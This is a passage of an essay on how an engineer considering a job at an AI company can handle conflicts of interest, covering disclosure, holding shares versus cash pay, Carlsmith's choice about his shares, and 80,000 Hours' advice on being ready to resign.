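An organisation can't know its employees' motives, and shouldn't need to. A writer on the EA Forum recommends treating altruism as an ideal that nobody can depend on. Important decisions would require openness, disclosure of conflicts of interest and approval from several people. The writer thinks detailed rules would work badly. An instruction such as "fly business class if being rested is worth the money" leaves the decision to the person who wants the better seat.

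The writer also suggested that when nobody can tell whether a small expense is altruistic or selfish, people should call it selfish and usually accept it anyway. Otherwise, a student group that wants a free dinner might persuade itself that dinners create future researchers. If its members can say that they like eating together, they have no reason to invent an argument. Donors who want results should be reluctant to pay for such dinners, but the members needn't feel guilty, and everyone else can save their objections for obvious extravagance.

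This is sensible advice for dinners, and it fits the experiments in which observers thought better of helpers who admitted what they stood to gain. The engineer could tell her friends that she wants the AI company's salary, without proving that her job is the best one for humanity. But a job matters much more than a dinner, and if the company's work is dangerous, admitting that she wants the money doesn't make it acceptable to take part.

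If the engineer discloses her interests, other people can take them into account. When 80,000 Hours refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky about what AI companies can do, it adds that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The engineer should likewise mention her shares when she advises on a release. Her colleagues still won't know whether the shares have changed her advice, so someone with nothing to lose from a delay should review it.

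Carlsmith's readers argued about whether people in such positions should own shares at all. One thought that people who evaluate a company's AI should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. Another thought that owning shares could help an employee argue for a delay, because she could tell her colleagues that it would cost her money too. Carlsmith considered whether companies should pay safety staff the same amount in cash. He was less sure about asking them to give up their shares for nothing, because researchers who care about both safety and money might then work on making AI more powerful instead. He decided to accept his own shares for now and reconsider later, and said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value.

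Reconsidering later is a weak safeguard if the shares keep rising, because changing course costs more every year. Paying safety staff in cash would be better, since it removes their stake in the share price without reducing their pay. An employee whose company won't do this can decide in advance when she will sell her shares and how much she will give away.

80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to be ready to quit and to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. It also tells them to notice if their jobs change, because it has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try other ones. Anyone who plans to leave and speak out if things go wrong should find out whether she would be free to do so. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it.

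If the engineer joins the AI company, she can make most of these commitments before her first day. She could keep her family's spending below the non-profit's $180,000 salary, so she can always afford to move there. She could also write down what would make her resign, such as the company releasing a system after her team had found it dangerous, or moving her to work that mainly makes its models more powerful. She should give the list to a friend who works elsewhere and ask him to read it back to her once a year.
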